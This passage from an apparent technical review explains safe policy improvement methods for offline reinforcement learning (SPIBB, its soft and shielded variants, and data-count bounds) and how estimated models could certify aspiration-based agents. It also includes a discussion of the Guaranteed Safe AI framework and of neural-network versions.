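The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the transition probabilities of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, because the baseline usually produced most of the data. On average over 40 runs of a small simulated customer-service problem, this approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, whereas a policy optimized on the plain estimates could be much worse than the baseline.

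The approximation is less useful if the baseline gives every action a nonzero probability. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that the approximation then treats the whole estimated model as exact and becomes ordinary optimization.

### How many visits a guarantee takes

Ordinary optimization on the estimated model is also safe with enough data. The amount of data required follows from the error limit $e$ in three steps. Returns are now discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return.

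1. An error of $e$ in the transition probabilities shifts the expected return by at most $eV_{\max}$ at each step. Summed over all discounted steps, this is at most $eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The new policy looks at least as good as the baseline in the estimated model. Both estimates can be off by the amount in step 1, so the true loss is at most $2eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. Setting this loss equal to ζ and solving for the number of visits gives the threshold.

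Laroche and colleagues state the threshold, with an additional factor of 2 inside the logarithm, as

$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

A small problem might have 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction in front is 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so the threshold is about 8.2 million visits. Each of the 100 state-action pairs must reach that threshold, so the dataset needs at least 820 million recorded steps.

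Most of this number comes from the fraction. A margin of 0.1 contributes a factor of 100, and a discount factor of 0.95 contributes 400, because small errors accumulate over roughly 20 steps. The confidence level has little effect, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the threshold by only 9%.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A baseline that rarely takes some action will never produce 8.2 million records of it. Laroche and colleagues' algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), drops the requirement that every pair reach the threshold:

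1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data.
2. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy and repeat until the policy stops changing.

The table shows what step 3 does in a state with four actions. The last column is for a relaxed variant, which can lower but not raise the probability of a rarely recorded action.

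| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimated value is based on too few records, so neither version takes it more often than before. The relaxed variant drops action 1, although the evidence against that action is just as limited.

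Copying works because the baseline's rarely recorded actions can count as part of the environment. After a well-recorded action, the agent may pass through several situations where it only copies the baseline. The baseline produced the data, so these stretches appear there in the right proportions. The agent therefore needs accurate estimates only of where it will next have a real choice, and it has at least $N_\wedge$ samples for those estimates.

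Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy loses at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\bigl[\mu(\pi,\hat M)-\mu(\pi_b,\hat M)\bigr],$$

where $\hat M$ is the estimated model and the bracket is the estimated gain over the baseline. The first term is twice as large as in the argument above, because the proof uses a looser limit on the error in each policy's return. Without an estimated gain, the 25-state example therefore needs 32.8 million visits for every pair on which SPIBB departs from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of two is unnecessary, which would bring the number back to 8.2 million, but they have not proved it.

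The guarantee is relative to the baseline, so someone who needs a guaranteed minimum return must bound the baseline's return separately. This is relatively easy because the baseline produced the data.

### Experiments with much smaller thresholds

In their experiments on small problems, Laroche and colleagues set the threshold by hand, mostly to values between 5 and 100. In the first test, an agent tries to cross a grid of 25 squares from one corner to the opposite one. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and in another direction otherwise. The baseline has an expected discounted return of 0.4, and the best possible policy reaches 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes. They trained a policy on each data set with every algorithm and computed the policy's true return. They reported both the mean return and the average over the worst 1% of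 runs.

Ordinary optimization on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a large data set. If such an action happened to turn out well, the optimizer produced a policy that relied on it.

SPIBB avoided this. The relaxed variant had one of the two best means, and the average of its worst 1% of runs stayed above the baseline, so fewer than 1% of its runs did worse than the baseline. The strict variant was slightly behind, and its worst 1% fell below the baseline only when a low threshold was combined with data sets of 10 episodes.

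The other methods had different problems:

- Robust planning never passed its own safety test with fewer than 50,000 episodes, so it always returned the baseline. Without the test, it kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
- A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely recorded actions matched the relaxed SPIBB on average, but only within a narrow range of penalties. A slightly smaller penalty had almost no effect, and a slightly larger one scared the agent away from the goal. Even at its best setting it had some disastrous runs on small data sets.
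- High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, was nearly safe and needed more data to improve. Laroche and colleagues ran it with the *t*-test and a permitted error of 0.9, which was the best compromise they found. This is a confidence level of only 10%, so the comparison shows little about how the method behaves at the levels its designers had in mind.

The second test used randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, almost any change is an improvement, and ordinary optimization did better than SPIBB on small data sets. When the baseline was close to the optimum, SPIBB was the only method that Laroche and colleagues judged safe in the worst 1% of runs. Their judgement allows for some loss. They consider a score of −0.5, which means falling below the baseline by half the gap between the baseline and the optimum,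 still good and in line with the theorem's margin ζ.

SPIBB's proof requires the baseline policy to have collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues collected the grid data with a uniformly random policy instead, SPIBB still beat its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the data had at most 20 episodes.

### What the theorem covers at these thresholds

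Laroche and colleagues note that the earlier guarantee for ordinary optimization would be trivial on all their data sets. That guarantee depends on the largest error $e$ over all state-action pairs. Some pairs hardly ever occur, so $e$ is 2, the value for distributions that don't overlap. SPIBB's guarantee depends instead on a threshold that the user can raise.

However, SPIBB's guarantee is also trivial at the thresholds used in the experiments. For the 25-state grid and δ = 0.05, the error limit is below 2 only with at least 13 visits. At a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is about 128, but a baseline with a return of 0.4 can lose at most 0.4 when no reward is negative. Ignoring the estimated gain, the theorem rules out no possible loss until about two million visits. For the random MDPs, with a threshold of 10, the first term is about 236. This margin allows every possible loss, including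 a loss of half the gap to the optimum.

Laroche and colleagues proved that strict SPIBB is safe with thresholds in the millions. In their experiments on two families of small problems, it was almost always safe with thresholds around 10. The relaxed variant usually did better than the strict one, but it has no safety guarantee at any threshold. The proof covers only finite tables of states and actions, so it doesn't apply to the neural version they tested.

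The safety observed across 100,000 runs is still useful evidence, but it comes from simulators where the experimenters could try many thresholds and see which worked. A user with one data set and no simulator has to guess the threshold, and the theorem doesn't help in the range where that guess will fall.

### A safety proof that failed

With SPIBB's threshold, one more visit can remove all restrictions on an action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead limits the total change in each state. The new policy may move probability between actions as long as the changes, each weighted by that action's error limit $e(s,a)$, total at most a chosen ε. The paper gives a proof of safety and reports better results than SPIBB.

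Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof does not hold. It assumes that the expected error limit at the next state-action pair is less than $1/\gamma$ times the current one, which restricts how fast uncertainty can grow along an episode. Consider a state with a single action that leads to one of two end states with equal probability. After 100 visits to the first state, each end state has about 50 visits. The error limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so it is about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times as large at the next step, while a discount factor of 0.95 allows a ratio of only about 1.05. With $n$ equally likely successors, the ratio is at least $\sqrt n$, so for any discount factor above zero there is an MDP that violates the assumption.

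Such cases are common. In Scholl and colleagues' tests on the random MDPs from the original experiments, no combination of baseline and data set they tried satisfied the assumption throughout when the discount factor was above 0.6.

The repaired method adds a requirement that, in every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline, judged by the average returns that followed each action in the data. The repaired algorithm loses at most $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least 1 − δ, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof requires independent returns for each state-action pair, so two overlapping returns from the same episode don't qualify.

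This version estimates one number per pair instead of a whole distribution over next states, so its error limit has no $2^{|S|}$ term. In the 25-state example, it could move all the probability from one action to another after about 2.7 million visits to each, a twelfth of what SPIBB's theorem requires. Scholl and colleagues still conclude that useful bounds take huge amounts of data. In their performance tests they set δ to 1, which gives up the guarantee, and the best member of the SPIBB family was again a heuristic without a proof.

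The error does not affect SPIBB itself, because its proof does not use this assumption. Scholl and colleagues list the strict version among the provably safe algorithms.

### Getting by with less data

The term $2^{|S|}$ makes the threshold grow in proportion to the number of states, even if each action has only a few possible outcomes. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove it by splitting every transition into a series of yes-or-no questions. Instead of asking which of five states comes next, they ask whether it is the first, then, if not, whether it is the second, and so on. Each question has two possible answers, so there are only four sets of outcomes to consider. The questions add intermediate states to the model, but their number enters the formula only through a logarithm:

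$$N_\wedge=\frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The splitting happens only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs as before. In the 25-state example, the threshold falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million visits. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million. For very small problems like the apple example, the new formula is worse than the old one.

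Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the required number of visits further by computing an interval for each yes-or-no probability from a beta distribution. They start from a uniform prior, so δ becomes a degree of belief given the data instead of a long-run error rate. Even then, 100 states require more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice. In their experiments they therefore chose a small threshold for SPIBB, computed the resulting ζ, and used the lower thresholds that their formulas give for the same ζ. This ζ is far too large to guarantee anything, but on the grid the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB.

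Knowledge about the environment can save much more data. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) assume that the user knows which transitions have the same probabilities, though not what these are. For example, if the agent can catch the same unreliable bus at two stops, it can pool the records from both. Before looking at any data, they also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee with another action.

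With thresholds of 200 and 1,000, and 1,024 runs per setting, each of these techniques reduced the data needed by up to two orders of magnitude on some benchmarks but did not help on others, where there was nothing to pool or discard. But pooling also means that a wrong estimate affects the agent's choices everywhere the shared probability occurs. In three of the five environments, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the permitted ζ. In a taxi simulation, however, ζ was about 2,895. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses and lowered ζ from 41 to 19.

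A policy that matches the baseline's average return can still occasionally fail disastrously. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that blocks dangerous actions before SPIBB starts to optimize. The user specifies the unsafe states and the target states. The algorithm uses the data to compute an interval for every transition probability. From these intervals, it computes each action's worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state before a target, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit, which is 20% in most of the experiments.

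The experiments used SPIBB thresholds between 3 and 7, with 1,000 runs per setting. When data were scarce, the shield generally improved both the mean performance and the performance of the worst 1% of runs. In a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

The shield has its own guarantee that, with high probability, every action it allows is within the limit. The risk over a whole episode can still exceed 20%, because the shield checks each action without counting risks already taken, and the agent need not follow the safest course afterwards. The user must also know in advance which transitions are possible. With fewer than about five records of an action, the intervals are so wide that the shield relies on this knowledge alone.

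Shielding also changes the policy that SPIBB falls back on. The algorithm removes the blocked actions from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the allowed ones. SPIBB's guarantee then compares the new policy with this altered baseline. If the household's trusted plan relied on a blocked action, the household may bring home fewer apples under the altered plan, and the guarantee doesn't limit that loss.

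## Can an estimated model carry the exact guarantee over, with a margin of error?

The methods in the last section estimate a model of the environment and search it for a policy that earns more than a baseline. An aspiration agent could use the same kind of model to hit a target. Heitzig's theorem holds only if the model's transition probabilities are exactly right, and estimated ones never are. But if we can bound the error in the estimated probabilities, we can also bound how far the agent's actual average return can be from its target.

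1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and use these frequencies as the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$.
2. Run Heitzig's algorithm in the estimated model with target $e$.
3. Bound the difference between the agent's expected return in the estimated model and in the real environment.

The estimated model is itself a finite MDP without cycles, so the proof from the first section applies, and the agent's expected return in the model is exactly $e$. All the error enters in the third step. That step uses a standard bound, but applying it to aspirations is our own idea, and so are the apple calculations.

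### The value-difference bound

Reinforcement learning researchers know the bound as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The bound measures the model's error by the sum of absolute differences used in the last section, called the L1 transition error:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bigl|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|.$$

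Imagine an episode of $H$ steps in which the first $k$ moves follow the real environment and the rest follow the estimated model. With $k=0$ the agent averages $e$, and with $k=H$ it averages its true expected return $\mu$. Raising $k$ by one changes a single move. Suppose the agent makes that move from state $s$ with action $a$. If it lands in $s'$, it can expect $u(s')=f(s,a,s')+e'$ from then on, because in the model it achieves every aspiration $e'$ that it passes on. The change in its expected return is therefore

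$$\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr]\,u(s').$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from $u$ leaves the sum unchanged. Let $W(s,a)$ be the distance between the largest and smallest values of $u$. If we subtract the midpoint between them, no remaining value is larger than $W/2$ in size, so the sum is at most $\tfrac12\Delta W$. Adding up all $H$ changes gives

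$$|\mu-e|\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\ \max_{s,a}\ \tfrac12\,\Delta(s,a)\,W(s,a),$$

where the maximum at step $t$ covers the states and actions that the agent could meet then. An average over the actions it actually takes gives a tighter bound. If the expected changes $f$ are estimates too, their largest error is added at every step.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most Δ everywhere, $W$ can't exceed the number of steps left, and the sum comes to $\Delta H(H-1)/4$. For 20 steps and Δ = 0.1, that is 9.5 out of a possible 20. Lobel and Parr show that this counts some errors more than once, because an episode that has already gone off course can't do so again. They track how much the real and predicted distributions of states overlap. At least $(1-\Delta/2)^t$ of the overlap remains after $t$ steps, which leads to the bound

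$$H-\frac{2}{\Delta}\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\bigr)^{H}\Bigr).$$

In the example, this lowers the limit from 9.5 to 7.2. With Δ = 0.5, the older bound is 47.5, which is useless for a return that can't exceed 20, while the new one is 16. The two bounds are nearly equal for small errors, so the simple sum is good enough whenever the margin is narrow enough to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that further progress has to come from how models are trained, since a sharper analysis could improve the bound only a little.

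### One data set for every target

The errors $\Delta(s,a)$ depend on the environment and the data, but not on any policy. With probability at least 1 − δ they all lie within limits the household can compute, and whenever they do, the bound holds for every policy at once, including policies chosen after looking at the data. The household can therefore use its whole record for planning, without holding any back for a safety test. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) also point out this advantage in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

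This matters more for aspirations than for maximization. A household that sets a new target each week, depending on how many apples are left, uses a new policy each week, and under the methods of the earlier sections each policy would need its own certificate. With a model, the household needs no new data when the target changes. It could even switch from counting apples to counting euros if it knows the prices.

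Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any method based on an estimated model needs at least on the order of $H^2S/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$ episodes to evaluate all policies to within $\varepsilon$. Here $S$ is the number of states and $d_m$ is the share of the data on the rarest state-action pair. The factor $S$ disappears for policies close to the best one in the estimated model. An aspiration agent can't rely on that exception, because its policies can lie anywhere between the minimizer and the maximizer.

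### Counting buses instead of apples

Suppose the household knows everything about the shopping trip except the probability $q$ that the bus arrives. It estimates this probability as $\hat q$, and the agent takes the bus with a target of 2.5 apples. If the agent reaches the market, it aims for $2.5/\hat q$ apples, and if not, it gets none. The distance $W$ is therefore $2.5/\hat q$, half the L1 error is $|q-\hat q|$, and the bound becomes

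$$|\mu-2.5|\ \le\ \frac{2.5}{\hat q}\,|q-\hat q|.$$

In this case the two sides are equal. With $\hat q=2/3$, the agent aims for 3.75 apples at the market. A margin of 0.25 apples then requires an error in $q$ of at most 0.25/3.75, or about 0.067. By the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, this takes

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 40}{2\times(0.25/3.75)^2}\approx 415$$

observed bus trips, or eight years of weekly ones. If the estimate came out at 0.6 instead, the agent would aim higher at the market and the household would need 513.

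The logarithm is of 40 rather than 20 because the plan now depends on the data. The plan brings too many apples if the estimate is too low, and too few if it is too high. Both errors are possible, so δ has to be split between them, which was not necessary for the two tests of a fixed plan in the earlier section.

The next table compares this with testing the bus plan on whole trips. The first column of numbers assumes the record matches the true averages, and the second allows for chance.

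| Method, for 2.5 ± 0.25 apples | Records needed with typical data | For a 95% chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trips, Hoeffding | 863 | 3,840 |
| Bus arrivals, Hoeffding | 415 | 494 |
| Whole trips, *t*-test | 186 | about 880 |
| Bus arrivals, normal approximation | about 190 | about 230 |

Most of the advantage is in the last column. With a fixed plan, the range has to leave room for both the margin and chance variation in the sample mean. The planner adjusts its purchases to its estimate, so the predicted average is always in the middle of the range and only the margin has to fit. The household also needs less data because it knows the probabilities of the agent's own coin toss at the market and doesn't have to estimate the toss's effect.

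Every observation of the bus helps estimate the model, whatever the agent bought afterwards. In the earlier record, where the agent chose at random and took the bus on one trip in three, collecting 415 rides takes about 1,245 trips. Importance weighting needed 3,896 trips from the same record for a margin of 0.25 apples, even after subtracting the target. Someone could also collect observations by watching the bus from the stop.

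The model also helps when a target is impossible, where the household learned very little from repeated NSFs. Suppose walking is no longer an option and the bus arrived on about a third of 415 rides. Then, with 95% confidence, $q$ is at most about 0.40, so no policy can average more than 2.4 apples and a target of 2.5 is impossible.

### When testing whole episodes takes less data

The apple example is an easy case for the model because only one number is unknown. A harder task might have 20 steps, 25 states, 4 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, with the same transition probabilities at every step. Suppose the household wants to estimate the average return to within 1. With Hoeffding's inequality, testing a fixed policy by running it takes at least 600 episodes, regardless of the number of states. For the estimated model, the simple bound requires an L1 error of at most 1/95 in the estimated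 transition probabilities for every state-action pair. By the formula from the last section, that takes about 450,000 visits to each of the 100 pairs, or at least 2.25 million episodes.

Sharper analysis reduces the number of episodes needed, but not enough to reverse this conclusion. Yin and colleagues calculate that the simulation lemma requires a number of episodes proportional to $H^4S^2/(d_m\varepsilon^2)$, and they reduce the $S^2$ to $S$. Their result covers only policies that depend on the time and the current state, whereas the simple bound also covers agents with memory, such as an aspiration agent, which remembers its aspiration.

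Testing whole episodes takes this little data only if the agent can follow the candidate policy to collect it. If the data come from another policy, the curse of horizon applies, and a model may be the better choice for long episodes, even with many states.

Modeling rare situations accurately takes a lot of data. If the agent reaches some state once in a thousand trips, collecting 415 records there takes about 415,000 trips. Having too few records matters little for a policy that also reaches the state once in a thousand trips, but a guarantee for every policy must also cover one that leads the agent straight there.

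A wrong choice of states does more damage, because extra data can't repair it. Suppose half of all days are dry, and the bus arrives with probability 5/6 on dry days and 1/2 on wet days, so the average is still 2/3. The agent that produced the record could see the weather and took the bus with probability 3/4 on dry days and 1/4 on wet ones, but the household's model has no state for the weather. Because most of the recorded trips were on dry days, the recorded arrival frequency approaches 3/4. A new agent that takes the bus every day therefore aims for 2.5/(3/4) = 3.33 apples at the market and averages 2.22, just outside the range. More records shrink the computed margin towards zero but don't correct this error.

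Testing the new plan on whole trips would find the true average, as would importance weighting if the first agent had recorded the probabilities of its actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models with measurable abstraction error, which is the error from describing the world too coarsely. A limit on that error could be added to Δ, but someone would have to establish the limit first.

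### Keeping to the baseline where data are thin

Like the SPIBB algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, an aspiration planner could copy the baseline's probabilities for rarely recorded actions. Let $B$ be the set of thinly recorded actions in state $s$. The upper end of the feasible interval becomes

$$\overline V(s)=\sum_{a\in B}\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\overline Q(s,a)+\Bigl(1-\sum_{a\in B}\pi_b(a\mid s)\Bigr)\max_{a\notin B}\overline Q(s,a),$$

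and the lower end has a minimum in place of the maximum. If the target lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way up this interval, the planner gives each copied action an aspiration at the same fraction of its own interval, and mixes the free actions to reach the same fraction of theirs. The average in the model is still exactly the target, by the same linearity as in the original proof.

Suppose the baseline is the random policy from the earlier record and few bus trips were recorded. The agent must then take the bus with probability 1/3 and can split the remaining probability between walking and staying in. With $\hat q=2/3$, its feasible interval shrinks from [0, 6] to about [0.67, 5.33], so it can still aim for 2.5 but no longer for 5.5. In return, an error in $q$ now affects only one day in three, and 58 observed bus trips are enough for a margin of 0.25 apples.

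If every action in every state is thinly recorded, the interval shrinks to a single point, the baseline's average, so the household can only aim for the number of apples it already gets. This is a serious restriction, because at the thresholds that SPIBB's theorem needs, almost every action in a realistic record would count as thinly recorded. The household would also have to bound the error in the baseline's estimated return, because its target is absolute.

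### Guarantees relative to a world model

A certificate from an estimated model comes close to what Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, demand of AI systems in general. Dima and colleagues cite that paper when they describe their own result as a "verifiable guarantee". It asks for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
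- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For the apple agent, these would be the estimated MDP with its error limits, the range from 2.25 to 2.75, and the proof together with the value-difference bound. The definition allows a set of world models, so the set of all models within the error limits qualifies. But the world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and the model without weather does not.

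Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. A short table of transition frequencies could reach level 3 if someone who knows the buses checked its list of states. A neural network trained on the same records would be at level 1.

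Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this still requires showing that the world model matches the real world. He would rather spend the effort on working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate models and data on initial conditions would be very hard to get. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the framework, counts these two among the most substantive critiques.

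Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the claim that no model could be accurate enough, including that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved in the model holds in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is the same expression as Lobel and Parr's overlap, and it falls to 36% after 20 steps when ε = 0.05. The reply also depends on being able to justify ε. For the bus, 415 rides justify a value of 0.067, but only if the rides are independent and have the same arrival probability.

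They also argue that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply seems to us the weakest because it shows at most that such a model could exist, perhaps inside the AI system, and not that people could inspect it or bound its error.

Their last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some strategies need weaker assumptions than others. A guarantee from a test on whole trips depends on future trips resembling the recorded ones. A guarantee from an estimated model depends on this too, and also on the model's states being the right ones. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish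 safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, execution or feedback.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs. The household can monitor its model by comparing the number of apples it gets with the number the model predicts. In the weather example, the shortfall is 0.28 apples per trip. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the household would need about 700 trips with that average shortfall to be 95% confident that the agent is missing its target. That is more than the 415 bus trips used to estimate the model.

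## Do these methods work with neural networks and language models?

The agents in the previous sections kept a table with an entry for every state and action. A video game or a conversation has too many states for such a table, so practical systems use neural networks, which estimate values or action probabilities for new states by generalizing from earlier ones. These estimates are rarely exact, and aspiration-based agents are unusually sensitive to errors in them.

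### Aspirations in Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy without a model of the environment. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little closer to $r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ (ignoring discounting). A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network and trains it in much the same way.

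In *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, a report on an internship with Heitzig, Dumas (2023) adapted both algorithms to aspirations. The simplest variant replaces the maximum with the value that lies a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, so $\lambda=0$ gives a minimizer and $\lambda=1$ a maximizer. However, the return that a given $\lambda$ produces depends on the environment. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent reaches a state worth $20\lambda$ with probability $\lambda$, so its average return is $20\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=1/2$ it averages 5, a quarter of the maximum.

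A user who wants a particular return has to give the agent a target, which the agent updates as it collects rewards. The agent could subtract each reward from the target, which Dumas calls a hard update, but this can leave a target that is impossible to meet. For example, an agent with a target of 10 might take a first action that brings either 15 or 1 with equal probability. After 15, it would have to lose 5 to meet the target, which it can't do. After 1, it can collect the remaining 9. Its return therefore averages 12.5 instead of 10.

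Like Heitzig's Algorithm 1, aspiration rescaling avoids this by giving the next state a target at the same relative position in its feasible interval. Without the transition probabilities, the agent can't compute the ends of the intervals, so it learns $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ alongside $Q$. Dumas proves that the rescaled targets average out correctly if all these values are exact.

A maximizer only needs its learned values to rank the actions correctly, whereas an agent with a target also needs the values themselves to be accurate. Suppose the apple agent is at the market with a target of three apples, and its learned values are half the true ones, at 1.5 apples for one pack and 3 for two. The ranking is right, so a maximizer would correctly buy two packs. The aspiration agent also buys two packs, because they appear to match its target, and gets six apples instead of three.

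### The 2023 experiments

Dumas tested the neural versions in three small environments, with returns scaled so that an agent that maximizes return gets 1. The easiest was a repeated bandit, in which the agent chooses among several options with noisy rewards. The others were a boat race on a grid and an empty room where the agent gets a reward only for reaching the exit.

Rescaling was unstable when the agent learned all three value functions together. In the bandit, the agent's estimates were too low, so it was too pessimistic about which targets were feasible. More generally, inaccurate early values led to poor strategies, and the agent could get stuck with one as it stopped exploring. Hard updates gave more stable results but have no guarantee.

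A later variant first trained two value functions as lower and upper bounds, then rescaled between them. After 100,000 steps in the bandit and the boat race, the policies for both bounds had settled, but the estimated values were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling had improved to match hard updates. Since the policies had already settled, this improvement supports Dumas's explanation that rescaling depends on accurate values. In the empty room, this variant did poorly. Dumas suspected that the two value functions had learned from different parts of the room, but did not test this.

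Dumas concluded that the results in bandits were promising but the algorithms were not stable enough to replace maximizing ones. The work was a single internship project using a standard network architecture, so its failures don't show that learned aspiration agents can't work.

### Learned aspirations since then

Heitzig's group turned to planning with a known model. *Aspiration-based designs 1 informal introduction* says the work began with learning algorithms and soon ran into problems. It names the Decision Transformer, a neural network that chooses actions to match a requested return, as the closest existing design. The Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes and does not guarantee achieving the requested return. SatisfIA lists reinforcement learning among its methods but reports no results from neural networks.

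Other researchers use the word "aspiration" for a minimum. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) uses an aspiration level to control how much a DQN explores. The agent explores widely until it finds an action whose estimated value exceeds the level, and then keeps using that action. In 100 simulations of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, it learned faster than an ordinary DQN. The aspiration level was 195 steps, so an agent that maximized its return would also have met it. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) also treats aspiration levels as minimums, training agents to surpass those of the people who demonstrate a task.

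### Testing the finished policy

A safety test doesn't require accurate action values, because it uses only the returns that the finished policy earns. The apple agent with halved values estimates that it is on target, but it actually brings too many apples. The two-sided test from the earlier section will reject this agent with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds depend on the number of episodes and the range or variance of the returns, but not on the number of parameters in the network. Certifying a range of 2.5 ± 0.25 apples takes 3,840 trips whether the policy is a short table or a network with billions of weights.

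The policy must stay fixed during and after the test. If the agent keeps learning, its policy changes and the certificate no longer applies. If the data come from another policy, the importance weights require action probabilities, which most networks can supply.

The test only rejects bad candidates, so something else has to produce a good one. Dumas's simplest variant might be enough. Although nobody can predict the return for a given $\lambda$, a designer can measure it. They could train agents with several values of $\lambda$, use one part of the data to pick the agent whose average return is closest to the target, and test that agent on the rest. In the example with an average return of $20\lambda^2$, they would choose $\lambda\approx0.71$ for a target of 10. This combination is our suggestion, and we know of no experiment that tests it.

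### SPIBB with a neural network

SPIBB copies the baseline policy for rarely recorded actions and optimizes over the rest. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural version, SPIBB-DQN, which trains a network towards

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'\in B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{a'\notin B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\Bigr)\max_{a'\notin B}Q(s',a'),$$

where $B$ is the set of rarely recorded actions in the next state $s'$. Laroche and colleagues prove that in a finite table these targets lead to the same values as the original SPIBB, so nothing is lost by dropping the explicit model.

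The proof of safety fails for SPIBB-DQN, the neural version, because SPIBB-DQN uses pseudo-counts instead of exact counts. With continuous states, the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so nearly every exact count would be 0 or 1. In the experiment, each record of the same action adds one minus its distance from the current state to the pseudo-count, or nothing if the distance is more than one.

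In a table, a count of ten means ten samples from the same distribution over next states, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. A pseudo-count of ten might come from twenty records at a distance of 0.5, none of them from the state itself. The inequality doesn't apply to this mixture unless we also assume something about how similarly nearby states behave. SPIBB's threshold also grows with the number of states, which is infinite here. The evidence for SPIBB-DQN's safety is therefore only empirical.

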